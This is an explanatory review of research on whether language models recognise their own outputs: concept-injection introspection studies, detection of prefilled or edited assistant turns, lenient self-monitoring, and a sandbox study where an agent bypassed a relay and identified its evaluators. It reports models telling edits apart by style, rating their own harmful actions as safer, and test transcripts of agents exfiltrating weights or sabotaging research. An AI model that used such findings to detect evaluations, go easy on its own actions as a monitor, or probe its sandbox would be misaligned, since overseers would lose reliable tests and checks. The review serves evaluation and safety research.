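G. and Lindsey say the model compares the answer with its earlier intention. But the edit doesn't isolate an intention, because the saved results for "Describe haggis" also contain the request. After the edit, an answer about haggis fits what the user seems to have asked. The model may be checking whether the answer suits the request, which an outsider could also do. The test is also small and covers one model, whereas *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 14 models.

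### A word put in the model's mouth

Lindsey (2026) ran a similar experiment on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The model reads a sentence and is asked which word comes to mind. The experimenter fills in an unrelated answer for the model, such as "bread", then asks whether it meant to say that or said it by accident. Claude Opus 4.1 normally calls it an accident.

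Lindsey then changed how the model had processed the sentence by injecting the concept "bread", which means adding a pattern for "bread" to the activations at the sentence's tokens. To obtain the pattern, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The conversation looks the same, and the experimenter still put the word "bread" there, but the model now often says that it meant to write "bread" and makes up a reason why the sentence brought bread to mind.

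Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, with several controls. Injecting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, so the disturbance alone can't explain it. Injecting the matching concept after the word, during the question about whether the word was an accident, did not produce the effect either. The model could still copy the sentence correctly, so the injection had not overwritten what it read. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and weaker in most other Claude models.

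Lindsey concludes that the model checks the word against its earlier activations, which normally contain a prediction of what it is about to say. This is closer to recognizing its own action than judging style would be, because the model's answer can change even when the visible words are the same. But when the injection works, the model accepts a word it did not write. At best, then, the check detects whether the model would have said the word, so a prefill that happened to match its plan would also pass.

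The injection may also make the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" looks like a sensible answer. A random word is both unplanned and a poor answer, and the experiment does not show which of these the model reacts to. A better test would prefill a word that suits the sentence just as well as the one the model had planned.

### Whether the reports depend on the state they describe

Most criticism has focused on another of Lindsey's experiments. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations, then asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

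Even a correct report may not depend on the state it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that changing a model's activations can change its report by a route that doesn't involve that state, which they call causal bypassing. At first they thought that Lindsey's experiment avoided the problem, since a pattern for capital letters is unrelated to the idea of having a pattern injected.

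Derek Shiller objected with the example of a playwright who has bet $1,000 on working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. In one scene, a scientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks what the patient notices. The playwright has the patient describe an aardvark, though the playwright has noticed nothing of the kind. Injecting a concept might likewise incline a model to mention it, and claiming to detect a thought would let the model do so.

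In reply, Lindsey changed the question so that a model could talk about any concept even if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 no longer needed to say "yes" to bring up the injected concept, but it still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials. In the experiment with the disowned word, a tendency to talk about bread could lead the model to defend "bread" as its answer. The result of injecting the concept after the word counts against this explanation, because that injection should have created the same tendency.

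A second worry is that a model may detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections. Even when "manipulated prompt" was an available answer, the models couldn't distinguish prompt manipulations from injections. Singh and colleagues note that a simple rule could also detect injections by reporting tampering whenever the activations are unusually large.

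A model may not need much sophistication to notice a disturbance in its activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed the activations at one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify that sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. The classifier was right 37% of the time even in an untrained network, compared with about 11% for guessing.

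Critics have also questioned whether the reports depend on which concept was injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models often detect an injection correctly but name the wrong concept, often guessing apples. In a stricter test, reported in *Introspection or entropy?*, researchers asked 14 open-weight models about one concept, such as oceans, while injecting either that concept or a very different one. No model was significantly more inclined to say "yes" when the two matched. Injections also weakened the models' confident answers to unrelated questions, including whether the Earth is flat. An injection could therefore make a model that normally says "no" more inclined to say "yes" without the model detecting the injection.

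These results weaken the evidence from injected thoughts more than the evidence from the disowned word, where the injected concept had to match the word. But they come from different models, and researchers outside Anthropic can't inject concepts into Claude. One attempt to repeat the injected-thought experiment, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B*, had no successes in 400 trials. It tested only two concepts on a compressed version of the model, so it doesn't rule out the ability in Llama. It also didn't try the disowned-word experiment.

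*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed reply, tracing how open-weight models detect injections. In Gemma 3 27B, some internal features respond to the injection and suppress others that would otherwise produce the answer "no". For some pairs of concepts, pushing the activations in either of two opposite directions led to detection, which a tendency to say "yes" along one direction cannot explain. In OLMo, this ability first appeared after DPO, the stage at which the model's lower entropy on its own text had spread beyond the assistant's turn.

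Macar and colleagues also found that models detect more than they report. When they removed the direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, while false reports of an injection rose from 0% to 7%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a similar gap in an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The model's middle layers carry a signal of the injection, but the signal fades in the last layers, and the model usually denies that an injection happened.

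None of this shows that the models represent their own states as their own, which Singh and colleagues ask for. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly may be the first stage of introspection rather than an alternative to it. That is possible, but detecting unusual activations would not enable an agent to determine whether it wrote the sentence it has just read.

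Training can make a model's reports about its internal state depend more on that state. According to *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), models fine-tuned in the ordinary way to report their own activations did well when the activations were left alone. When researchers changed the activations directly, the reports mostly did not change to match. Including such changes in the training fixed most of the problem without reducing accuracy on unchanged activations.

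## Noticing that its past messages were edited

A chat model keeps no record of its own between replies, so anyone who controls the software around it can change its earlier messages or add ones it didn't write. The model can detect this only from the text itself or from how it processes that text.

Developers often write part of a model's turn for harmless reasons. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for developers, recommended supplying the first words of Claude's reply to make it skip the introduction, use a certain data format or stay in character. Safety researchers do it to put a model in situations that rarely arise on their own. For example, to test whether an agent would continue sabotage it had begun, they give it a transcript in which it apparently already has. They also write the start of a model's answer to a harmful request, so that it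 begins by complying. Some schemes for controlling an untrusted model edit or replace what it writes.

The sabotage test can mislead if the model can tell that it didn't write the transcript. A model that would continue its own sabotage might refuse to continue someone else's, leading its developers to wrongly conclude that it was safe. To behave this way consistently, it would have to recognize inserted sabotage reliably and never mistake its own for an insertion. Even a model that isn't trying to deceive anyone may refuse simply because it didn't start the sabotage, which reveals little about what it would do if it had started it.

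### A test with unimportant questions

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Andy Wang, Parv Mahajan, David Africa and colleagues define prefill awareness as a model's ability to tell inserted or edited assistant messages from those it produced in the current interaction. Harmful text is a poor way to test this, because a model that refuses to continue a message beginning "I want to take over the world because" may have noticed that the words aren't its own or may just object to them.

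The researchers therefore asked about everyday preferences. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions with two possible answers, and removing duplicates left 1,527. Each model answered every question in seven different wordings, and the researchers kept a question for a model only if it chose the same option all seven times. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5 and at least 327 for each of the eight models in the main experiment.

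The researchers then inserted text in one of three places:

- **Reasoning:** a few sentences of reasoning that lean toward one option and break off mid-sentence.
- **Start of the answer:** about 25 words in favor of one option, also cut off mid-sentence.
- **Earlier turn:** a complete earlier reply in favor of one option, after which the user asks for one final answer.

Some of these prefills argued for the option the model normally preferred, and others against it. In the main results, a separate instance of the tested model had written the prefills after being told which option to support.

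For one question, Opus 4.5 had to choose between a wildflower garden and a manicured lawn, and it normally chose the garden. The researchers inserted an earlier reply praising lawns as Opus's own, then had the user ask for a final answer. Opus replied, "Honestly, I'd flip to wildflower garden", and explained that its first answer had leaned toward what people conventionally value. When the researchers then asked whether any of its messages had been inserted, it said it had written them all.

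### Detection and resistance

Opus returned to its usual answer in this example, but it treated the inserted reply as its own. Wang and colleagues therefore measure detection and resistance separately. Detection means that the model says, when asked, that it did not write some of the earlier text. Resistance means that it ends up with a position other than the prefilled one, usually its normal position.

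In the detection test, the model had to say after its reply whether all of its earlier messages were genuine, answering "me" or "not me" immediately, without reasoning. When the prefill argued against its preference, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 34% of the edits to its reasoning, 35% of the edits to the start of its answer and 9% of the edits to an earlier turn. It never answered "not me" for an unedited conversation, and its balanced accuracy was between 55% and 68%.

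Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of the edits to its reasoning and 66% of the edits to its answers, with few false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing.

Opus 4.5 resisted 48.6% of the edits to its reasoning, but these were often not the edits it detected. It flagged the edit but still went along with the inserted opinion in 28% of cases where the start of its answer was edited. When an earlier turn was edited, it returned to its usual opinion but claimed all the text as its own, also in 28% of cases. Across all models and types of edit, detection and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08.

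Resistance by itself is weak evidence of recognition. A model that reliably prefers wildflowers will tend to return to them no matter who wrote the message praising the lawn. A further experiment included questions that Opus 4.5 had answered less consistently. The more consistently it had answered a question, the more often it resisted, but how often it detected the edit hardly changed.

Detection depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Opus 4.5 did worse when the question didn't mention prefill attacks and asked only whether it had written every word. Under the strongest prompting, it flagged 95% of the edits to its reasoning. For edits to an earlier turn, its balanced accuracy rose from near chance to about 70% when it could reason first or when the question listed signs to look for.

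A warning at the start of the conversation also raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But it made Opus doubt some of its genuine messages too, and Opus abandoned unedited answers in 12% of cases, up from 1% without the warning.

### Style and opinion

To find out which features of a prefill the models react to, Wang and colleagues had four other models, including GPT-4o, rephrase the prefills while keeping the opinion, the arguments and the approximate length. This let them compare the effect of another model's wording with the effect of an opinion the model doesn't share.

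The table shows these effects as odds ratios. If an event has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and an odds ratio is the number by which a change multiplies those odds. A ratio of 1 means no effect. For example, foreign wording multiplied Opus 4.5's odds of flagging a prefill by 4.73, which would raise a detection rate of 20% (odds of 0.25) to 54% (odds of 1.18).

| Model | Detection: foreign wording | Detection: opposed opinion | Resistance: foreign wording | Resistance: opposed opinion |
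|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.73 | 1.74 | 1.60 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.73 | 1.77 | 1.13 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.72 | 0.71 | 6.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.99 | 3.72 | 0.61 | 13.5 |

In the Claude models, detection of edits depends mostly on wording, while resistance depends mostly on opinion. The 1.60 for Opus 4.5 falls to about 1.07, which is indistinguishable from no effect, when the analysis accounts for some questions provoking more resistance than others. Gemini 3 Flash doesn't fit the Claude pattern, because an opposed opinion had a large effect on its detection and foreign wording had none. An opposed opinion increased resistance in all eight models, but the link between wording and detection may be specific to Claude.

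An attempt to disguise the prefills gives stronger evidence that Claude relies on style. This time, the model writing the prefills saw five of its own ordinary answers and could imitate them. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for edits to its reasoning and to zero for other edits, while Sonnet 4.5's fell from 89% to 4% for edits to its reasoning. These prefills also came from outside the conversation, so a model with a private record of what it had written should have kept noticing them. The Claude models seem instead to compare the text with how they usually write, which an outsider who knew their style could also do.

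The researchers also had the prefills rewritten in conspicuous styles: pirate talk, capital letters with many exclamation points, and a cutesy internet dialect. Opus 4.5 flagged 88% to 93% of them. Gemma 3 27B flagged only 1% of the texts in capitals but 96% of those in the internet dialect, so it can notice a foreign style if the difference is large enough. Qwen3-coder accepted nearly all the pirate talk as its own, perhaps because it treated the style as a cue to role-play.

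When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged an edit to its reasoning, it cited an unusual structure 97% of the time. This was mostly the visible tag that marks the start of reasoning, which Opus rarely writes in reply to a casual question. The tag was visible because some companies don't let outsiders write into a model's hidden reasoning, so the researchers had to put the reasoning in the reply. The tag makes the 95% detection rate less impressive, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because it also appears in the unedited examples that the researchers published, and Opus rarely flagged unedited conversations. Models' explanations are also an unreliable guide to what they react to, as the experiments on Llama's prefill verdicts showed.

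### Objecting to harmful text

Safety researchers mostly use prefills on serious subjects, where a model has other reasons to object. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with 331 questions about ethics and about statements such as "Increasing my power is the highest priority for me". Opus 4.5's resistance to edits to its reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy at detecting those edits fell from 67% to 53%.

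When replies resisted the inserted text, they almost never attributed it to someone else. In one example, the inserted turn argued that it was wrong to wake a niece for school. Opus reversed that position and said its first response was "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote the beginning of a reply to a harmful request (a prefill), let the model finish it, and asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. When the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models described an average of 25% of these replies as intended. The difference between unedited and prefilled replies was largest for Qwen3-14B, which described 87% of its unedited replies and 13% of its prefilled ones as intended.

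But a model can say it didn't mean a reply without noticing that someone else wrote the beginning. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, Qwen3-14B and two other Qwen models almost always answered no, with or without a prefill.

Nguyen and colleagues also edited six models to remove the direction in their activations associated with refusing requests. The models then claimed prefilled and unedited replies as their own at almost the same rate. This suggests that the models had disowned prefilled replies because the replies were harmful, not because they recognized that someone else had written them. The evidence isn't conclusive, since removing a random direction also reduced the difference between the two rates in most cases. Training could make the models more accurate about whether they had intended a reply, but not about whether it had been tampered with.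 It also made most of the models easier to attack with prefills.

### Transcripts of agents at work

Agents produce longer transcripts, full of tool calls and error messages, which give a model more evidence about whether it wrote them. Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent does something seriously wrong, such as exfiltrating model weights or sabotaging research. They cut each transcript off at a late point, had a model continue it, and then asked the model whether it had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88% of the transcripts.

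That figure doesn't show how well Opus 4.5 recognizes its own work, because the researchers had no transcripts in which it had done such things. A model that always answered "not me" would have scored 100%. Opus might also have answered "not me" simply because it didn't believe it would behave that way.

The missing comparison also makes it hard to interpret how models continue these transcripts. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct about 94% of the time, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models may be better behaved, but they may also be better at noticing that the history isn't theirs or that they are in a test.

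Harmless tasks allow a proper comparison because researchers can easily collect a model's own transcripts. Six models produced transcripts of coding runs, other agent tasks and ordinary chats, then judged which were their own. The results varied widely with the task and the wording of the question. With the basic question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on coding runs but only 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% on coding runs and 74% on chats. When the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to reason first, its score on coding runs fell to 52%. A model with a general ability to recognize its own work should score more consistently than this.

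Several clues that have little to do with authorship influenced the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini was shown a successful run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process."

Another clue came from Inspect, the software that ran the tests. It stored an identifier with each GPT-5.2 message and added it to the message as an encoded tag when reloading some of the transcripts. The tags didn't show up in the transcript viewer, but the tested model could read them. Opus 4.5 correctly said it had not written one tagged message, explaining that it would not put hidden tracking data in its replies. When the researchers removed the tags, Opus's answers about chats shifted by 24 percentage points. Its answers about coding runs shifted by about 8 points in the other direction, though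 that comparison used only 47 transcripts.

Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing almost every coding run, including most of its own successful ones. When the question explained prefill attacks in detail, however, its balanced accuracy on coding runs was 86%. It could not have scored that high while denying most of its own runs, so its tendency to deny them must depend on how the question is worded.

In these comparisons, each model judged a different set of transcripts. To give all models the same material, the researchers took 198 existing conversations and replaced one assistant message in each, usually with a message by another model. Fourteen models rated how likely a given message was to be a replacement. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen replacement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen original, so guessing scores 50%. Opus 4.6 scored 80%. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 34%,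 so it tended to find the originals more suspicious. But the tested models hadn't written the original messages either, so a model could do well by spotting the message that didn't fit the rest, without recognizing anything as its own.

Models rarely mentioned the replacements unless asked. When told only to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. In one test, the researchers replaced a message in a conversation about a Holocaust denier with a paragraph about a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the probability of an insertion at 100% when asked, but when told to continue, it ignored the paragraph and carried on. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model missed an edit just because it didn't mention it. *Prefill awareness*, a March 2026 post by Africa, Souly and colleagues, had already described the ability as inconsistent, shallow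 and rarely spontaneous.

### Newer models and better tests

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 are among the newest models in these experiments, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each released several newer ones since. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, which is closer to a measure of how well a model resists prefills than of whether it detects them. The summaries of Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 give no figure for prefill awareness.

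Wang and colleagues recommend that developers measure prefill awareness before releasing a model and report detection and resistance separately. They also advise evaluators to make prefills more realistic and to look for hidden tags and other formatting differences in the raw requests that reach the model.

The imitation experiment suggests that evaluators can make prefills more realistic by basing them on the tested model's ordinary output. This nearly eliminated detection in Opus 4.5 but reduced resistance less. A model may therefore claim a disguised prefill as its own and still not continue it as it would continue its own words. To check this, evaluators would need to compare how the model continues the prefill with how it continues similar text it wrote itself, but they seldom have such text for serious misconduct.

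## Judging work it has just done

Developers often have a model check its own work. A coding agent may review its own patch (a set of changes to a program) before anyone adopts it, and an assistant with access to email may decide whether the message it is about to send is safe. The easiest way to get such a check is to ask a follow-up question in the same conversation. This also takes little extra computation, because the software can reuse intermediate results it saved while the model was working. AI review has become routine at some companies. Anthropic runs it on nearly every proposed change to its code, according to the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, though a human still has to approve the change.

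A model that judges its own work too leniently is a poor safeguard. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models are lenient on their own work mainly when it appears in their own part of the conversation. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to judge an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as the model's own. It differs from self-preference because the action stays the same and only its presentation changes.

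### Who wrote it and where it appears

The experiments vary who produced the action and how the model sees it. The author is either the judging model or another source, such as a different model or a person. There are three presentations:

- **New conversation:** a user's message contains the action and asks for a rating.
- **Earlier turn:** the action stands in the assistant's turn, and the user then asks the model to rate it.
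- **Same turn:** one request asks for both the action and a rating, so the model rates the action right after writing it.

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. All ten date from 2024 or 2025.

Two of the main datasets involve code. For the first, the models wrote patches for problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, and rated how correct the patches were. The researchers chose problems that an older Llama model had failed to solve, and ran each project's tests to see which patches worked. For the second, the researchers planted comments in the code that looked like maintainers' notes but encouraged security holes, such as database queries that an attacker could alter. They kept only the patches that followed the comments. The models then rated the security risk or decided whether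 to approve the patch.

The other two datasets involve computer use. One has 200 scenarios written in advance, half of them about phishing or other scams. In the second, an assistant threatened with replacement handles a company's email and can forward confidential documents to outsiders.

### Higher ratings for bad patches

Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separate working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a random working patch gets a higher rating than a random failing one, so guessing scores 0.5. The score for spotting replaced messages works similarly.

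| Presentation | The model's own patches | Another model's patches |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | no figure given |
| Earlier turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The model put about 1 in 100 pairs of its own patches in the wrong order when it rated them in a new conversation, and about 11 in 100 when it rated them in the same turn.

The two columns may come from different judges. The main text gives Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, but according to a figure caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the difference between the columns could partly be due to the change of model. The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 isn't affected, because both figures are in the first column.

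AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a judge that added one point to every patch's rating would keep the same AUROC. It fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones. The scale could explain part of this difference, since a patch already rated 9 out of 10 has little room to rise. Either way, the ratings become less useful for deciding which patches to reject.

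The bias also affected decisions. In one setting, it made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such extreme reversals were uncommon, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction. The computer-use results leave out cases in which a model denied taking the harmful action or substituted a safer one, so they cover only cases in which the model went along with the premise that it had taken the action.

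The effect can appear even when the model had no choice. In *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, a 2025 precursor to this research, models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of its own patches, and found no consistent change in its bias. The bias sometimes weakened after longer reasoning. They suggest this happens because the software removes the reasoning from the conversation, which makes what remains less like what the model produced.

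### Saying "you wrote this"

Models' risk ratings depended more on whether a patch appeared in their own turn than on what they were told about its author. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in a new conversation and either told them that they had written the patch, told them that another model had, or didn't mention the author. Each model's average ratings across these conditions were usually within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Ratings fell much further when the model's own patch appeared in its own turn, with no statement about the author.

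*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* seems to contradict this. Ten models each picked 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, from a list of 200. They then rated selections labeled either "your own selection" or "another language model". All ten gave higher ratings under the first label. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was about 4.9 under the first and 4.5 under the second, whether or not the model had made the selection itself.

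The two results are closer in size than they appear to be. A shift of 0.4 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. A label therefore probably has a small effect, which is easier to detect when no right answer constrains the ratings. The large effect comes from the structure of the conversation.

### Recognition, commitment or a shared blind spot

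Khullar and colleagues think that the models recognize their own answers in some way. Their main evidence is an experiment in which models rated each other's patches as well as their own. Presenting a patch in the assistant's turn instead of in a new conversation raised its rating most when the judge had actually written it, and often had no effect when another model had. If the format just made models more generous, it should have raised every rating equally.

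A possible flaw in this comparison is that it varied what the judges were told as well as who wrote the patch. According to an appendix, the researchers told the judges when a different model had produced the output. The main text instead describes inserting other models' patches as if the judge had written them.

Readers of the LessWrong summary of *Self-Attribution Bias* asked whether models rate their own actions leniently because the action appears twice in the conversation, or because of the exchange that precedes it. The published prompts for rating correctness contain the patch only once. Under either explanation, a model would also be just as lenient toward another model's patch in the same position.

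Style recognition can't fully explain the bias either. In a new conversation, the models were hardly more lenient toward their own patches than toward others', although the style was the same. The bias seems to require both that the model wrote the patch and that it judges the patch in the original conversation. Similarly, at one stage of OLMo-3's training, the model was less uncertain on its own text only when that text appeared in the assistant's turn.

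Models can be much less likely to recover from an error when it appears in their own turn, even if they didn't write it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is 1 minus the ratio of the success rate for errors in the model's turn to the rate for errors in the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own turn has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average for 14 open-weight models that don't reason before answering was 64.5%.

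But the two versions also differ in what the model has to do next. It has to reply to a user's message, but it can stop if the error is in an answer it has apparently just given. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average, which suggests that the models often fail to start checking. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Khullar and colleagues always asked for a rating, so a failure to start checking can't explain their result.

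Another explanation is that a model tends to stand by an answer it has given. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it either advice that supposedly came from another model or no advice, and let it answer again. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when the first answer was hidden. When the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model, it changed the answer about as often with that answer visible (33.2%) as with it hidden (31.3%).

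Gemma was therefore not just sticking to whatever answer it saw. It must have relied on the conversation to know which answer was its own, since a single letter in a fixed sentence has no style to recognize. A statement about authorship did make a large difference here, perhaps because it contradicted what the conversation implied. In the test with insecure patches, the statements accompanied text in a user's message, where nothing suggested that the model was the author.

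If commitment alone explained the effect, a model would defend any patch in its own turn, whoever wrote it. This happened in some settings, such as the 200 computer-use scenarios, where models gave lower risk ratings to actions in their own turn even though they hadn't chosen them. With code, however, the effect often disappeared when another model had written the patch. Ten models also judged other writers' essays about ethical dilemmas. On average, only three were more lenient when the essay appeared as their own, and the other seven were harsher.

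Most of these results would make sense if a model stood by text it treated as its own, and treated any text in its own turn that way unless it looked foreign. A single letter, unlike a long patch, is too short to look foreign. This would be a weak form of recognition, since a good imitation should also pass as the model's own work. Researchers could test the explanation by having another model imitate the judge's patches, as they did with the prefills that Claude Opus 4.5 stopped noticing. They would also need to ask the judge who wrote each patch, because a lenient rating doesn't show that the judge would claim to have written it.

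Shared blind spots are a different problem. A model that introduces a bug because it misunderstands a programming library will probably miss the bug when it reviews the code, even in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues compared the same model's ratings of the same patches, so a shared blind spot can't explain why the ratings changed with how the patches were presented.

### Why fixed test sets overrate self-review

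Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed collection of actions that other models or people produced. They can label these actions once and reuse them, but the collection leaves out the case where the bias is strongest, when a model judges its own actions. Both self-review formats scored 0.99 on another model's patches (see table), so a developer who saw only those scores would have no reason to avoid either format.

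The developer might also choose the wrong cutoff. Suppose the failing patches in the test set get ratings around 3 and the working ones around 9, so the developer rejects everything below 5. If the monitor rates its own failing patches 3 points higher, most of them will pass. To find this out in advance, the developer would have to test the monitor on actions the monitor has just taken.

The problem extends to "confessions", a technique in which a model reports on its own misbehavior after finishing a task. A researcher working on this technique wrote in the discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias* that confessions use the earlier-turn format. After seeing the results for pairs of models, the researcher concluded that monitors in this format judge their own work more leniently.

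Safety researchers have long worried that a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals, would cover for its copies when asked to monitor them. Khullar and colleagues think scheming is very unlikely to have caused their results, which also appear in ordinary bug fixing. A model's leniency toward its own actions is therefore weak evidence of scheming, and a model that isn't scheming can still be an unreliable monitor of itself.

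### Reviewing in a fresh context

The simplest remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent, recommends this because Claude "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". In the new conversation, Claude sees the changes and the criteria, but not the reasoning behind the changes. The guide also warns that a reviewer told to find problems will usually report some even when the work is sound.

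Direct tests of whether reviewing in a fresh session finds more errors are less encouraging. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The F1 score combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of real errors found. Fresh-session reviews scored 28.6%, not significantly different from the 27.1% for a single review in the original session. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh-session reviews. The paper's first version reported that fresh sessions also clearly beat a single review, but that advantage disappeared when Song excluded a run with unverifiable records.

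This is a weak test of self-attribution bias because Claude had not made the planted errors. Even in the original session, it was looking for someone else's mistakes, and the bias is usually weaker for those. A better test would use errors the model made itself.

A model that reviews its own work in a fresh context still has the same blind spots, so a different model might catch errors it misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used the same planted errors and found that one fresh review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7% of them, while two fresh reviews by Claude caught 42.7%. But the combination was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models.

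How much self-review helps may also depend on how much the model has already checked. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) reports opposite outcomes when the coding agents Claude and Codex reviewed their own drafts. Its explanation is that one of them had verified more while writing, which left less for a review to add.

A fresh session can help for reasons unrelated to leniency. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a session in which GPT-6.1 Sol had worked on one program for over eight hours. After a restart, 52 of its next 55 comparisons with a reference program covered the same syntax-highlighting outputs, although only one of the 173 failing tests involved highlighting. Its number of passing tests did not rise in the next hour. Two fresh sessions that started from the same code looked at many more features and passed more tests within half an hour. But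 on two other programs, the old session kept improving, and a fresh one led early by only about half a point.

Anthropic also advises developers to give Claude a check it can run, such as a test suite. A test gives the same result wherever the patch appears in the conversation, but it catches only the errors its author thought to test for.

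## Finding out what machine it runs on and what state it is in

An agent may also need to know what machine it runs on, who put it there, and how much room it has left to work in. It can use its tools to find some of this in files and network settings. Other facts concern the state of the model itself, and the agent can't read them unless the scaffold writes them into its prompt.

### What an agent learned inside a sandbox

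Researchers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which systems and data the agent can reach. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes one such test in *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* The institute placed OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there. At first, the researchers blocked all outside connections except the internal relays through which the agent reached its language models.

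The agent identified the institute, the cloud provider and the hardware, and inferred the full name of the employee operating the agent. It also worked out how the institute routed its requests to language models, and reconstructed an accurate timeline of part of the institute's research. Most of the clues were ordinary by-products of running software, such as names in network settings, version numbers and the agent's own configuration files. The agent built the timeline from a list of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, whose names showed what the researchers had been working on.

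The researchers tried to close the gaps after each round, but the agent kept finding more inventive ways to recover the same information. For example, when they added a relay to hide the institute's addresses, the agent bypassed it and learned the institute's name from another source.

Removing every clue may not help either. AISI warns that an emptied environment can suggest a test, since computers in normal use are full of files, accounts and traces of earlier work. Hiding who runs a test can therefore make it harder to hide that it is a test. To hide both, researchers would have to fill the sandbox with convincing signs of ordinary use.

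The agent concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, partly from what it already knew about the institute's work. That conclusion is less impressive than naming the right institute and employee, which an agent couldn't do by always giving the same answer. An agent that always suspected a test would also have been right here.

The experiment shows what an agent can find when someone tells it to look. An agent busy with another task might never open the same files, or might read them without drawing any conclusion. The agent in the experiment also worked from external clues and needed no internal signal.

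The agent also investigated only part of the system it ran on. Its scaffold and tools ran in the sandbox, but it used a relay to reach the language model, which ran on another machine. The files it searched therefore described only the machine that carried out its commands. An agent that reports "I am running on this server" may be right about where its tools run but wrong about where its weights are.

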